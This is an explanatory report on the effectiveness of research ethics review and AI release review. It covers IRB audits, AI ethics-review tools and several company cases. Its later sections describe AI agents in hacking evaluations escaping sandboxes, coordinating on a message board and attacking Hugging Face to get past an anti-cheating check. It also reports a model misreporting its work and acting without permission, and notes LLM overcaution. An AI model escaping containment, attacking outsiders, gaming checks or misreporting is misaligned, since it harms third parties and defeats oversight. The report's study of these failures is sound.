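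One reason is that Stanford asks researchers to consider what happens when others build on their work or a company copies it, not the immediate dangers of the research. Some early statements did discuss immediate dangers, such as a robotic device injuring people in a laboratory trial. The organisers considered this a misunderstanding, because the IRB handles risks to participants, and rewrote the instructions to make the division clearer. The division is sensible for participants, but the IRB's approval criteria concern only research subjects, so both reviews could leave out the risk that the robot injures someone outside the laboratory.

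The timing of a review also affects what reviewers can flag. The Stanford panel reads a proposal before the researchers have settled the details, so it can ask what a tool is for but may not be able to tell that a test will overload a stranger's server. Conference reviewers can read exactly what the researchers did, but only after the work is done.

Severe but unlikely harms are also difficult to find in the counts, because a tally of themes gives the same weight to a chemical tool that could help a poisoner as to a teaching app that a student might use to cheat. Stanford's concern score does not separate severity from likelihood either, since a panellist might give a 3 to a likely minor harm or an unlikely catastrophe.

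Perhaps few of the projects carried such risks. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff could screen out about half of the proposals before they reached the faculty panel, because many posed no substantial risk to society. Two of Hantke's interviewees said that few conference submissions had ever raised serious ethical concerns. A small sample may also contain no examples of a rare danger by chance. If one project in 200 could cause a disaster, a set of 160 proposals would have a 45% chance of containing none, and even perfect reviewers would have no such project to report.

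What people flag evidently depends on what the form asks, not only on the projects themselves. Reviewers marked twice as many areas of concern after NeurIPS changed its form, and the toxicity researchers noticed the danger in their software because of an example in the instructions. Conference reviewers have also accepted papers on experiments that endangered outsiders while they ran, such as the Minnesota study of flawed Linux patches.

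One of Hantke's interviewees suggested sending the ethics committee a random sample of the papers that nobody flagged, to find out how much reviewers overlook. NeurIPS had 12,819 such papers in 2023. If 1% of them had a serious problem, reviewers missed about 128, and a random sample of 500 should include about five.

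## How well do ethics boards perform when tested or observed?

Sending reviewers a proposal with known faults is the most direct way to find out what they miss. Researchers and government investigators have tested American medical ethics boards this way, and others have recorded such boards at work. Facebook's published accounts of its research review describe no such test, so the closest evidence comes from medical boards. This comparison may make company reviews look better than they are, because company reviewers may include no outsiders, may lack the power to reject a proposal, and often have to consider people outside the experiment.

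### Three flawed protocols

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols, or research plans, to boards at 32 major universities with medical colleges for their 1982 paper, *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*. Twenty-two boards took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form.

No board approved any of the protocols as submitted, but their reasons varied a great deal. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards objected fairly consistently to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them. It also reports that a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Presumably those boards accepted the study design and asked only for other changes, such as a better consent form.

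After a reply like that, a researcher will normally fix the faults the board named and resubmit the protocol. If the board complained only about the consent form, the revised study would meet every objection and still have a bad design and an unresolved ethical problem.

A board can refuse nearly every flawed protocol and still miss serious faults. Suppose a protocol has three faults and the board has a 60% chance of noticing each one, independently. It will notice at least one 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), but all three only 22% of the time (0.6³). Goldman and Katz's headline result is like the 94%, whereas the people in the revised study would depend on something closer to the 22%. A second reading might catch some of the remaining faults, but by then the board may only be checking that the researcher has made the changes it asked for.

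The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design was not a board's job. That is hard to reconcile with the Common Rule, under which boards now judge whether the risks are reasonable given the importance of the knowledge a study may produce. A study that cannot answer its question produces no knowledge to weigh against the risk. One teaching hospital's board, described in a 1984 study that the National Academies also summarise, deferred some protocols because their designs seemed unlikely to answer the research question, which made risk and benefit hard to compare. Boards still differ on such matters. Thomas Harter, who chairs an IRB, says in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* that federal rules leave boards to decide how best to apply the criteria, and that this raises concerns about inconsistency.

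The 22 boards evidently knew they were taking part in a study. They may have been more careful than usual because someone would compare their answers, or less careful because no patient was at risk.

### The fake medical device

GAO, the congressional audit office, avoided this problem by not telling the boards they were being tested. Kutz (2009) described the undercover test to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators sent a protocol for testing it on people to three independent boards, which are private and review other organisations' research.

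Two boards balked at the protocol. One asked for the results of the animal tests it mentioned, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators could not answer convincingly, so they withdrew. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third board asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand, then approved the study unanimously. In its minutes, it described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as a reason not to assess the risk further. It did not check the FDA's online database, which had no record of any clearance, and it never saw the animal results. The board had also approved trials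 for major drug companies. After the test it agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed, according to GAO.

None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career. Even the two careful boards assessed whether the plan made sense without verifying that the people behind it were real.

One of the three boards approved the device, which suggests a miss rate of 33%, but three boards are far too few to establish the rate for boards in general. The exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this result, runs from about 1% to 91%. If 30 of 90 boards had approved the device, the interval would have been roughly 24% to 44%.

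The calculation also assumes a random sample, but GAO searched online and chose three boards whose initial paperwork was less burdensome than others'. Boards that require less paperwork may also review studies less carefully, so the average board could well be better than this test suggests. But a dishonest company would choose boards the same way, and it needs only one approval. If every board had a one-in-three chance of approving the device, a company that tried three would get at least one approval about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³).

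There was some demand for easy approval. GAO also set up a fictitious review board, which had a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised it as offering "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it materials for adding a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries.

A technology company's own reviewers would be harder to fool with an invented colleague, but a false or careless statement about risk could mislead them just as easily. Meta's automated system, for example, makes most of its decisions from a questionnaire that the product team fills in, so a wrong answer could make further review seem unnecessary, as the false FDA clearance did.

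Neither GAO nor Goldman and Katz included a sound protocol for comparison. A board that refused everything would have passed both tests.

### What boards talk about

Tests with planted faults show how boards handle unusually bad proposals. To see how boards handle ordinary ones, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009 for *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012). They also read each application, noted which of the Common Rule's criteria it did not adequately address, and checked whether the board had raised those criteria.

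The table's consent row covers all 104 reviews. The other rows include only reviews where the criterion was relevant and the application did not fully address it.

| Criterion | Reviews counted | Board discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 104 | 98% |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 87% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 79% |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 75% |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 46% |
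| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 43% |
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 40% |

Boards almost always discussed consent, and in 88% of reviews they questioned it or asked for changes. But more than half the time they didn't mention a gap in the weighing of risks against benefits, the criterion most likely to stop a dangerous study. They also didn't mention most gaps in safety monitoring, without which an experiment could start hurting people without anyone noticing. Boards in the two tests focused on consent too. It was the only thing Goldman and Katz's boards consistently objected to, and the board that approved GAO's device had asked for simpler wording.

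When nobody mentions a risk in a meeting, a member may already have thought about it at home and decided that it was acceptable, or staff may have dealt with it beforehand. Charles Lidz is happy for boards to leave some criteria to staff with a good checklist, which would free time for questions about safety. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, he calls the discussions thoughtful and serious but adds, "They just sometimes don't cover everything." However, mentioning a criterion is weak evidence of a good review, since a board can discuss a risk and still misjudge it. The recorded boards were also at leading institutions and had agreed to be recorded, so less confident boards may do worse.

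Boards' attention to consent does not reliably produce better consent forms. In the 1970s Bradford Gray and colleagues surveyed 61 institutions for the National Commission, the body that wrote the Belmont Report. Boards had changed half the projects or asked for more information about them, most often about consent. But on average the revised forms were no more readable or complete than the originals. Even so, 96% to 99% of each group surveyed, researchers as well as board members, thought that review had protected people at least to some extent. That is a reason to be cautious about treating the Stanford researchers' satisfaction as evidence that review works.

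Rereading approved studies can also reveal problems that ethics boards missed. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reviewed 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded in the early 1990s. Two people read each protocol's documents and rated their ethical concern from 1 to 5. They gave 14% of the protocols a 4 or 5, and all of those involved more than minimal risk. The problems included consent forms that suggested patients might benefit from experimental drugs when this was very unlikely.

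This worrying figure is the share of approved studies that had serious problems. It differs from the miss rate, which is the share of seriously flawed studies that reviewers approved. If 14 of every 100 approved studies were bad and boards had stopped another 14 bad ones, they would have missed half. If they had stopped another 126, they would have missed only a tenth. The committee sampled only approved studies, so it could not tell how many bad ones boards had stopped.

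### What remains unmeasured

Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of American boards covered 43 studies. Much of this research concerns how boards operate, such as how long they take and whether different boards reach the same decision about the same study. Consistency is useful, but boards can agree on a wrong decision. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) pointed out that the published studies had not tried to measure boards' effect on people's welfare or rights. It recommended randomised trials, or studies that follow research projects over time.

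Boards seem to be good at following procedure. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, used official decision charts to work out what level of review each of 313 approved protocols should have had. Of the 140 that had gone to a full board meeting, 97.8% matched the charts. But a board can give a study the right level of review and still make the wrong decision about it.

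What inspections find depends heavily on how thorough the inspectors are. According to GAO, 52% of OHRP's routine inspections found that the board itself had broken the rules in some way, while the FDA put only 4% of its inspections in its most serious category. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because OHRP's counts any formal finding against a board and the FDA's counts only the worst. OHRP also says its inspections are more thorough, since its staff sit in on a meeting and read more protocols. It completed only 29 routine inspections between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. Some boards had approved research without enough information about the risks to participants.

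In 2024, the regulators still had no validated measure of effectiveness, and they held a public webinar on the problem. According to OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the speakers discussed four approaches: monitoring studies after approval, accreditation and peer review, participants' experiences, and the quality of boards' deliberations. The four did not include mock protocols, which GAO had suggested.

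Luke Gelinas, who chairs boards at the review company Advarra, warned against judging a board by whether participants come to harm, because people can be hurt in a well-reviewed study and unharmed in a reckless one. He is right about any single study. Over thousands of studies, much of the luck would average out, but differences in how dangerous the studies were would not.

Outsiders also need permission to watch a board at work, and the most important boards may refuse. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, says in Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* that none of the major for-profit boards agreed to take part in his research. According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 48% of certain investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. A technology company can just as easily refuse to let outsiders observe its internal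 reviews.

### AI as an ethics reviewer

Testing an AI reviewer is much easier than testing a board, because it can read any number of mock proposals. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes an AI tool that reads proposals in the social sciences and humanities and reports on their ethical problems. Steph Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution. Austrian law does not require ethics review for social science, so many researchers there have no committee to ask. The tool is meant to help them prepare, not to replace a committee. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and Claude wrote the first version of the tool's instructions.

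Grohmann tested the tool on 25 fictional proposals. She had a different AI model, ChatGPT-4o, write each one from a topic and an ethical problem she specified. In one, a surgeon wants to interview patients recovering on his own ward. The proposal promises that participation is voluntary and won't affect care, and mentions almost in passing that the interviewer is also the ward's lead consultant. The tool identified the conflict and called the study unacceptable in its current form, because patients might not feel free to refuse the doctor treating them.

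The tool found the planted problem in 24 of the 25 proposals. The exception was a plan to offer homeless people incentives to find work. Grohmann considered this an attempt to make people conform, but the tool assessed it as benign. She concedes that many human reviewers would have done the same.

That is a success rate of 96%, with a 95% interval of about 80% to nearly 100%. But all 25 proposals contained a planted problem, so a tool that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Also, the more concerns a report lists, the more likely it is to include the one the tester had in mind. For the surgeon's interviews, which would last 30 to 45 minutes, the tool made other suggestions, some of them sensible: assessing patients' capacity to consent on the day, providing an advocate and perhaps excluding people on certain painkillers.

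Evidence from a related task suggests that overcaution is a real possibility. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* compared AI models with human reviewers at judging bias in scientific studies. The models were stricter and less accurate than the reviewers, and often held studies to an impractical ideal.

A fairer test would use pairs of proposals, such as the surgeon's study as written and the same study with an independent interviewer. If the tool's objections to both were equally strong, it would not be detecting the conflict of interest. People should also write the proposals, as Grohmann plans for future tests, because one AI model may write flaws that another detects unusually easily.

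In other trials, AI only found facts for reviewers. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, summarise Japanese clinical research documents. A single assessor judged that both models correctly extracted the study's design and its risks and benefits in all ten runs. But the instructions strongly affected which benefits to participants GPT-4o listed. With customised instructions, it listed the same two every time, both from the protocol. With standard instructions, it listed between three and eight, including the protection of personal information, which is a duty of the researchers and not a benefit of taking part. A board that relied on the longer list might accept risks it should have refused. In a similar trial, *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of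 Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, GPT-4.1 was about 82% accurate on average at identifying what consent forms allowed researchers to do with data.

Newer models would probably do better on all these tasks, but tests would still need to include harmless cases. A better model could also overlook harm to people who aren't participants in the research. The first version of EthicAlly's instructions asked for reviews of research "involving human participants" and dealt mainly with their welfare, consent and privacy. Grohmann later added the effects on vulnerable and marginalised communities. Given the Minnesota plan to send flawed patches to Linux developers, a tool with the original instructions might flag the developers' lack of consent but not the risk to people whose computers run Linux. A technology company testing an AI reviewer would therefore also need to plant dangers to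 people outside the study in its test cases.

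## When reviewers object, does the experiment stop?

Once reviewers recognise that an experiment is dangerous, someone still has to refuse permission or persuade the experimenters to change their plan. Their chances of success depend on who has the final say. An IRB's refusal is binding under the US federal rules, but many other reviewers can only give advice, often to the people who want to run the experiment.

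Five public cases, two at universities and three at companies, show what can happen when reviewers object. They are not a representative sample because refused experiments seldom become public, so a success rate calculated from them would probably be too low.

### Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds there, posting more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary members. The invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The people who argued with these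 accounts had not agreed to take part, and the experiment broke the platform's rules, as the Swiss research magazine Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) noted.

Before researchers ran a secret AI experiment on Reddit, a university ethics committee warned them that the study would be "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee recommended that they justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow this advice. The university said that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" and that the researchers themselves were responsible for the project.

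Before the experiment began, the committee had identified two of the things that later made people angry, but it had no power to require changes. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university was still standing by its approval of the study when the story broke. The committee may also have been too accommodating, since it seems to have approved the study with advice attached when it could have withheld approval until the researchers had fixed the plan. A refusal would have been much harder to ignore, even though, by the university's account, it would not have been legally binding either.

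The experiment also changed after the committee had reviewed it. According to the forum's moderators, the approved plan was to use arguments based on people's values. The researchers then switched to personalised arguments, using an AI model to guess a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The moderators said the researchers had not consulted the committee about the switch. Profiling strangers is more intrusive than the plan the committee had reviewed. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get their board's approval before changing an approved study, unless they need to remove an immediate hazard to subjects. Without such a rule, even a binding decision covers only the original plan, not later changes.

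The researchers did not have to use an unsuspecting public. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything there. A defender of the study could say that telling people about the AI would have ruined it, because they might argue differently with a machine. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist whom Horizons interviewed, says that participants in a study provide a service and must therefore know about the risks, even if they are low.

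The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The team decided not to publish its results. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including consulting online communities before future experiments. Reading the proposal more closely would not have helped much on its own, since the committee had already noticed the problems. Consulting the community might help, because moderators can ban an account even when a committee's decisions are not binding.

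### Cambridge's refusal of Aleksandr Kogan

A committee at Cambridge refused a controversial project, but by then it could not prevent most of the damage. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, also had a private company, Global Science Research. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge response to Facebook data scandal 'inadequate'* (2018) reports that he used a Facebook quiz app to gather profile information on 30 million people, then passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later said that as many as 87 million people might have been affected.

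In 2015 Kogan applied to the University of Cambridge for ethical approval to use GSR's data in his academic research, and the university rejected his application, according to its 2018 statement. A member of the university's ethics committee writes in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Don’t blame Cambridge for Facebook’s privacy crisis* that the psychology department's committee refused permission first and the university committee upheld the refusal on appeal. The people who used the app had consented, but most of the data came from their Facebook friends, who had not. Correspondence described in Research Live's *Researcher in Facebook scandal questioned in parliament* shows that the committee thought Facebook's approach to consent fell far below the ethical standard it expected.

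This objection was sound and, within the university, effective. Kogan was applying again when Facebook asked for the data to be deleted, and he withdrew the new application.

The committee's refusal came too late to prevent the data collection. GSR ran its app in 2014 and began supplying data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, that year. Kogan applied for approval in 2015, and only to reuse information that GSR had already collected. The committee also had no authority to recover data from a political consultancy. Its refusal did prevent Cambridge academics from building research on data taken without consent.

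Kogan nevertheless told a parliamentary committee in 2018 that the university had reviewed and approved his academic work. He may have meant a separate university project from 2014, which he describes in Varsity's *Cambridge researcher revealed he had access to ‘very sensitive, private’ Facebook messages*. That project collected the private messages of between 1,000 and 2,000 people. He says that an ethics committee approved it beforehand and that all the users gave explicit consent. But the messages also involved the people those users corresponded with, so the project raised the same question about other people's consent as the quiz app.

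An earlier review of the app might have made a difference. Cambridge regarded GSR's work as commercial and therefore outside its academic approval process, and a critic quoted by Times Higher Education accused the university of failing to follow its own ethics code. If the university had required staff to submit their outside research on people, a committee could have raised the friends' lack of consent before the app collected any data. Kogan might still have gone ahead through his company, but he would have been defying his employer.

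### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI gave its reviewers access to an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, before releasing it to the public on 24 and 25 April 2025. Some of the reviewers were uneasy about it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

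A week later the company published an unusually frank account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before release, an update went through four kinds of check:

1. Automated tests measured its performance on prepared tasks, such as mathematics, coding and conversation.
2. In-house experts spent time talking to it, to see whether it behaved well. Staff called these "vibe checks".
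3. Safety tests looked mostly at whether a malicious user could get direct help in causing harm. A failure here could block the launch.
4. An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but the release process included no test for it. Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results because of a few people's impressions. They released it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". OpenAI now says this was the wrong decision, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers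 it the biggest mistake in the affair.

The A/B test was a particularly poor way to settle the disagreement. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test, so the good result did little to show whether the testers were right. Only the testers had evidence that did not depend on users enjoying the conversation.

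OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. It didn't have to cancel the release over an objection as vague as "slightly off", and a company that always did so would release very little.

OpenAI acted faster once the model was public. By Sunday 27 April, staff saw that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

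### The test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more formal check for new models, a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 description of its safety practices, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the process.

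But some people had apparently used GPT-4 before the board looked at it. In late 2022, according to an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, Microsoft quietly tested the unreleased model on Bing users in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. An earlier article, Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, described evidence that a Bing chatbot was behaving badly there in late 2022, months before its launch in the West.

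In 2024 Microsoft told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. It then corrected itself, saying that the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* reports a claim that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and says that the company's lead counsel denied the allegations.

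Microsoft's correction makes the central fact fairly secure, though who knew what inside OpenAI remains disputed. It also fits the company's 2023 statement, because the safety board could have reviewed GPT-4 properly before its official launch and still have missed the Indian test. Later approval could not protect people who had already used the chatbot. The case also shows how a rule about releases can fail to cover experiments. A company might sincerely believe that a small trial is not a "first release", even though the distinction made no difference to the people using Bing in India.

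### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The company had planned to release the model in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that OpenAI's new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

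This is good evidence that internal testing can stop a valuable product, and that OpenAI had learned something from GPT-4o. The company had previously only tracked deception, but now treated it as a reason to cancel a launch. The concerns were also much more specific than a feeling that something was off, which must have made them easier to defend.

The timing also made it easier to hold the model back. OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very awkward then, so the decision does not show what OpenAI would do at a less sensitive time. The delay was also not very long. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System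 Card* (2026), the safety report on the model's successor.

| Case | Power of the reviewers | Who had the final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich's Reddit experiment | Advice | The researchers | The experiment ran without the recommended changes |
| Kogan's application | Binding, but only on academic use | The university's ethics committee | Refused, after his company had collected the data |
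| GPT-4o update | Testers could report doubts | OpenAI's managers | Released, then withdrawn within days |
| GPT-4 test in India | Review required before a first release | Microsoft, in practice | The test ran before the board reviewed it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers could report test results | OpenAI's managers | Not released |

The two OpenAI releases had similar arrangements and opposite results because in both cases managers decided how much weight to give the reviewers' evidence. In 2026 they accepted it. Nobody has reported that a senior executive wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra and lost the argument, so the case doesn't show whether the safety team could have won such an argument. At Cambridge, Kogan wanted to go ahead and appealed. His is the only one of the five cases in which reviewers, in this instance a university's, are known to have held out against someone determined to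 proceed.

### Would a company that blocks a release also block an experiment?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after training and testing it, so the experiments had already taken place. Cancelling the release protected future customers, but not any third party whose computer the model might have reached during a test.

Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe during internal work as well as after release, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In practice the two need different safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out containment in isolated computing environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for use inside the company, and protection against misuse for public release. A model can fail the misuse check after months of research in which only containment applied.

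A company is also under less pressure to cancel a bad experiment than a bad release, because few people outside the team will know that the experiment is happening. A bad release can injure millions of customers, who will know whom to blame, while an experiment may injure one outsider, who may never learn where the attack came from. In June 2026, three months before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI decided to let an evaluation continue.

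A better reason for treating experiments more leniently is that they produce the evidence used to judge releases. OpenAI knew about GPT-6.1 Astra's deception because it had tested the model. A reviewer who blocked every test of a model that might misbehave would leave the company ignorant of the faults that should keep it off the market. This is a reason to make a test safer before it runs, for instance by cutting off the model's internet access, but it doesn't justify running the test while the model can reach other people's computers.

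OpenAI has shown that it can halt research. In July 2026 its models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI immediately paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed whether each project could safely resume. The company also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August many projects were still waiting for stronger security, and OpenAI said this had caused great cost and delay.

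*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, and that the company said it expected to need more. These decisions were expensive, and they are evidence that people inside the company have the authority to stop work. Yet both pauses came after OpenAI's AI had done something unauthorised to outsiders, so they limited further harm but did not prevent the first incident.

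The closest public example of OpenAI blocking an experiment in advance is in the same August statement. The company said that its largest planned training run of that kind was on hold while it did smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the company's own safeguards. A cautious reviewer might have asked for this pause, and it happened before the run could hurt anyone. But OpenAI described it as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence of a model's hacking ability. The company did not mention a reviewer objecting to the run, or say whether anyone could have kept it on hold if OpenAI's leaders had wanted to start.

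## Why did review not prevent the AI test incidents of 2026?

In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that models doing hacking exercises had attacked real people or companies. The attack on Hugging Face began with a routine capability evaluation, in which OpenAI gave its models such exercises with some of their safeguards switched off. A review can only work by changing the decisions of the staff who run the tests, but the published reports cover those decisions in much less detail than the models' behaviour.

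### From a hacking exercise to a real attack

OpenAI's exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI gave them to agents, AI models that can use software tools and work on long tasks without human help. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block internet access. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

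The agents got around these restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says that between 11 and 13 July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into software run by a customer of Modal, another company.

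About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, after the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. But METR found that they had already worked out how to produce correct answers and mainly wanted to know how the automated scoring worked, because they expected it to check whether they had cheated. The agents seem to have attacked a company largely to get past this check, which OpenAI had not built, as far as METR knows.

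### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report gives enough dates to reconstruct the main decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
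| 5 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, then rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning that OpenAI reports | Resumed hacking evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |
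| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face |

In May the agents were still in training, which rewards a model for completing tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. The research model behind the July attack trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, and thinks this probably made them more likely to come up with a message board. If staff had paused the training in May, they might have closed the agents' route to the internet and also kept the model from learning to look for one.

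The clearest chance to stop the run came on Saturday, 27 June. OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let it continue. They may have thought that a hacking test would naturally look like hacking. Responders seem to have discovered only on 5 July that agents had gained administrator-level access on 26 June. But on 27 June they already knew that agents were using an internal service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the exercise. A plan written before the test could have required them to stop the run if that happened. Without one, they had to decide over the weekend how much unplanned hacking to allow.

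By 7 July the staff also knew that agents had taken over an internal service and overloaded it until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking evaluations two days after discovering the break-in. Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, then exploited a separate weakness that nobody had known about.

The repair addressed the weaknesses the agents had used, but not their tendency to look for new ones. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But one team had observed the board in May, and responders had connected it to the evaluation on 27 June. Anyone reviewing the restart would have needed to hear from both that team and the responders.

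The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA now advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work after an incident. Their guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is voluntary and appeared three months after OpenAI's restart, but the agencies based it on existing cybersecurity practice.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the exercises concerned agents' activity that weekend inside its own network, which had played no part in the attack. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The first steps to shut the runs down came about five and a half hours after the alert.

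OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes each signal look more obvious than it was, but by 7 July agents had already broken out of their exercises, so staff no longer had to imagine that this could happen.

### The British government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a company. It tests developers' models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking challenges on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

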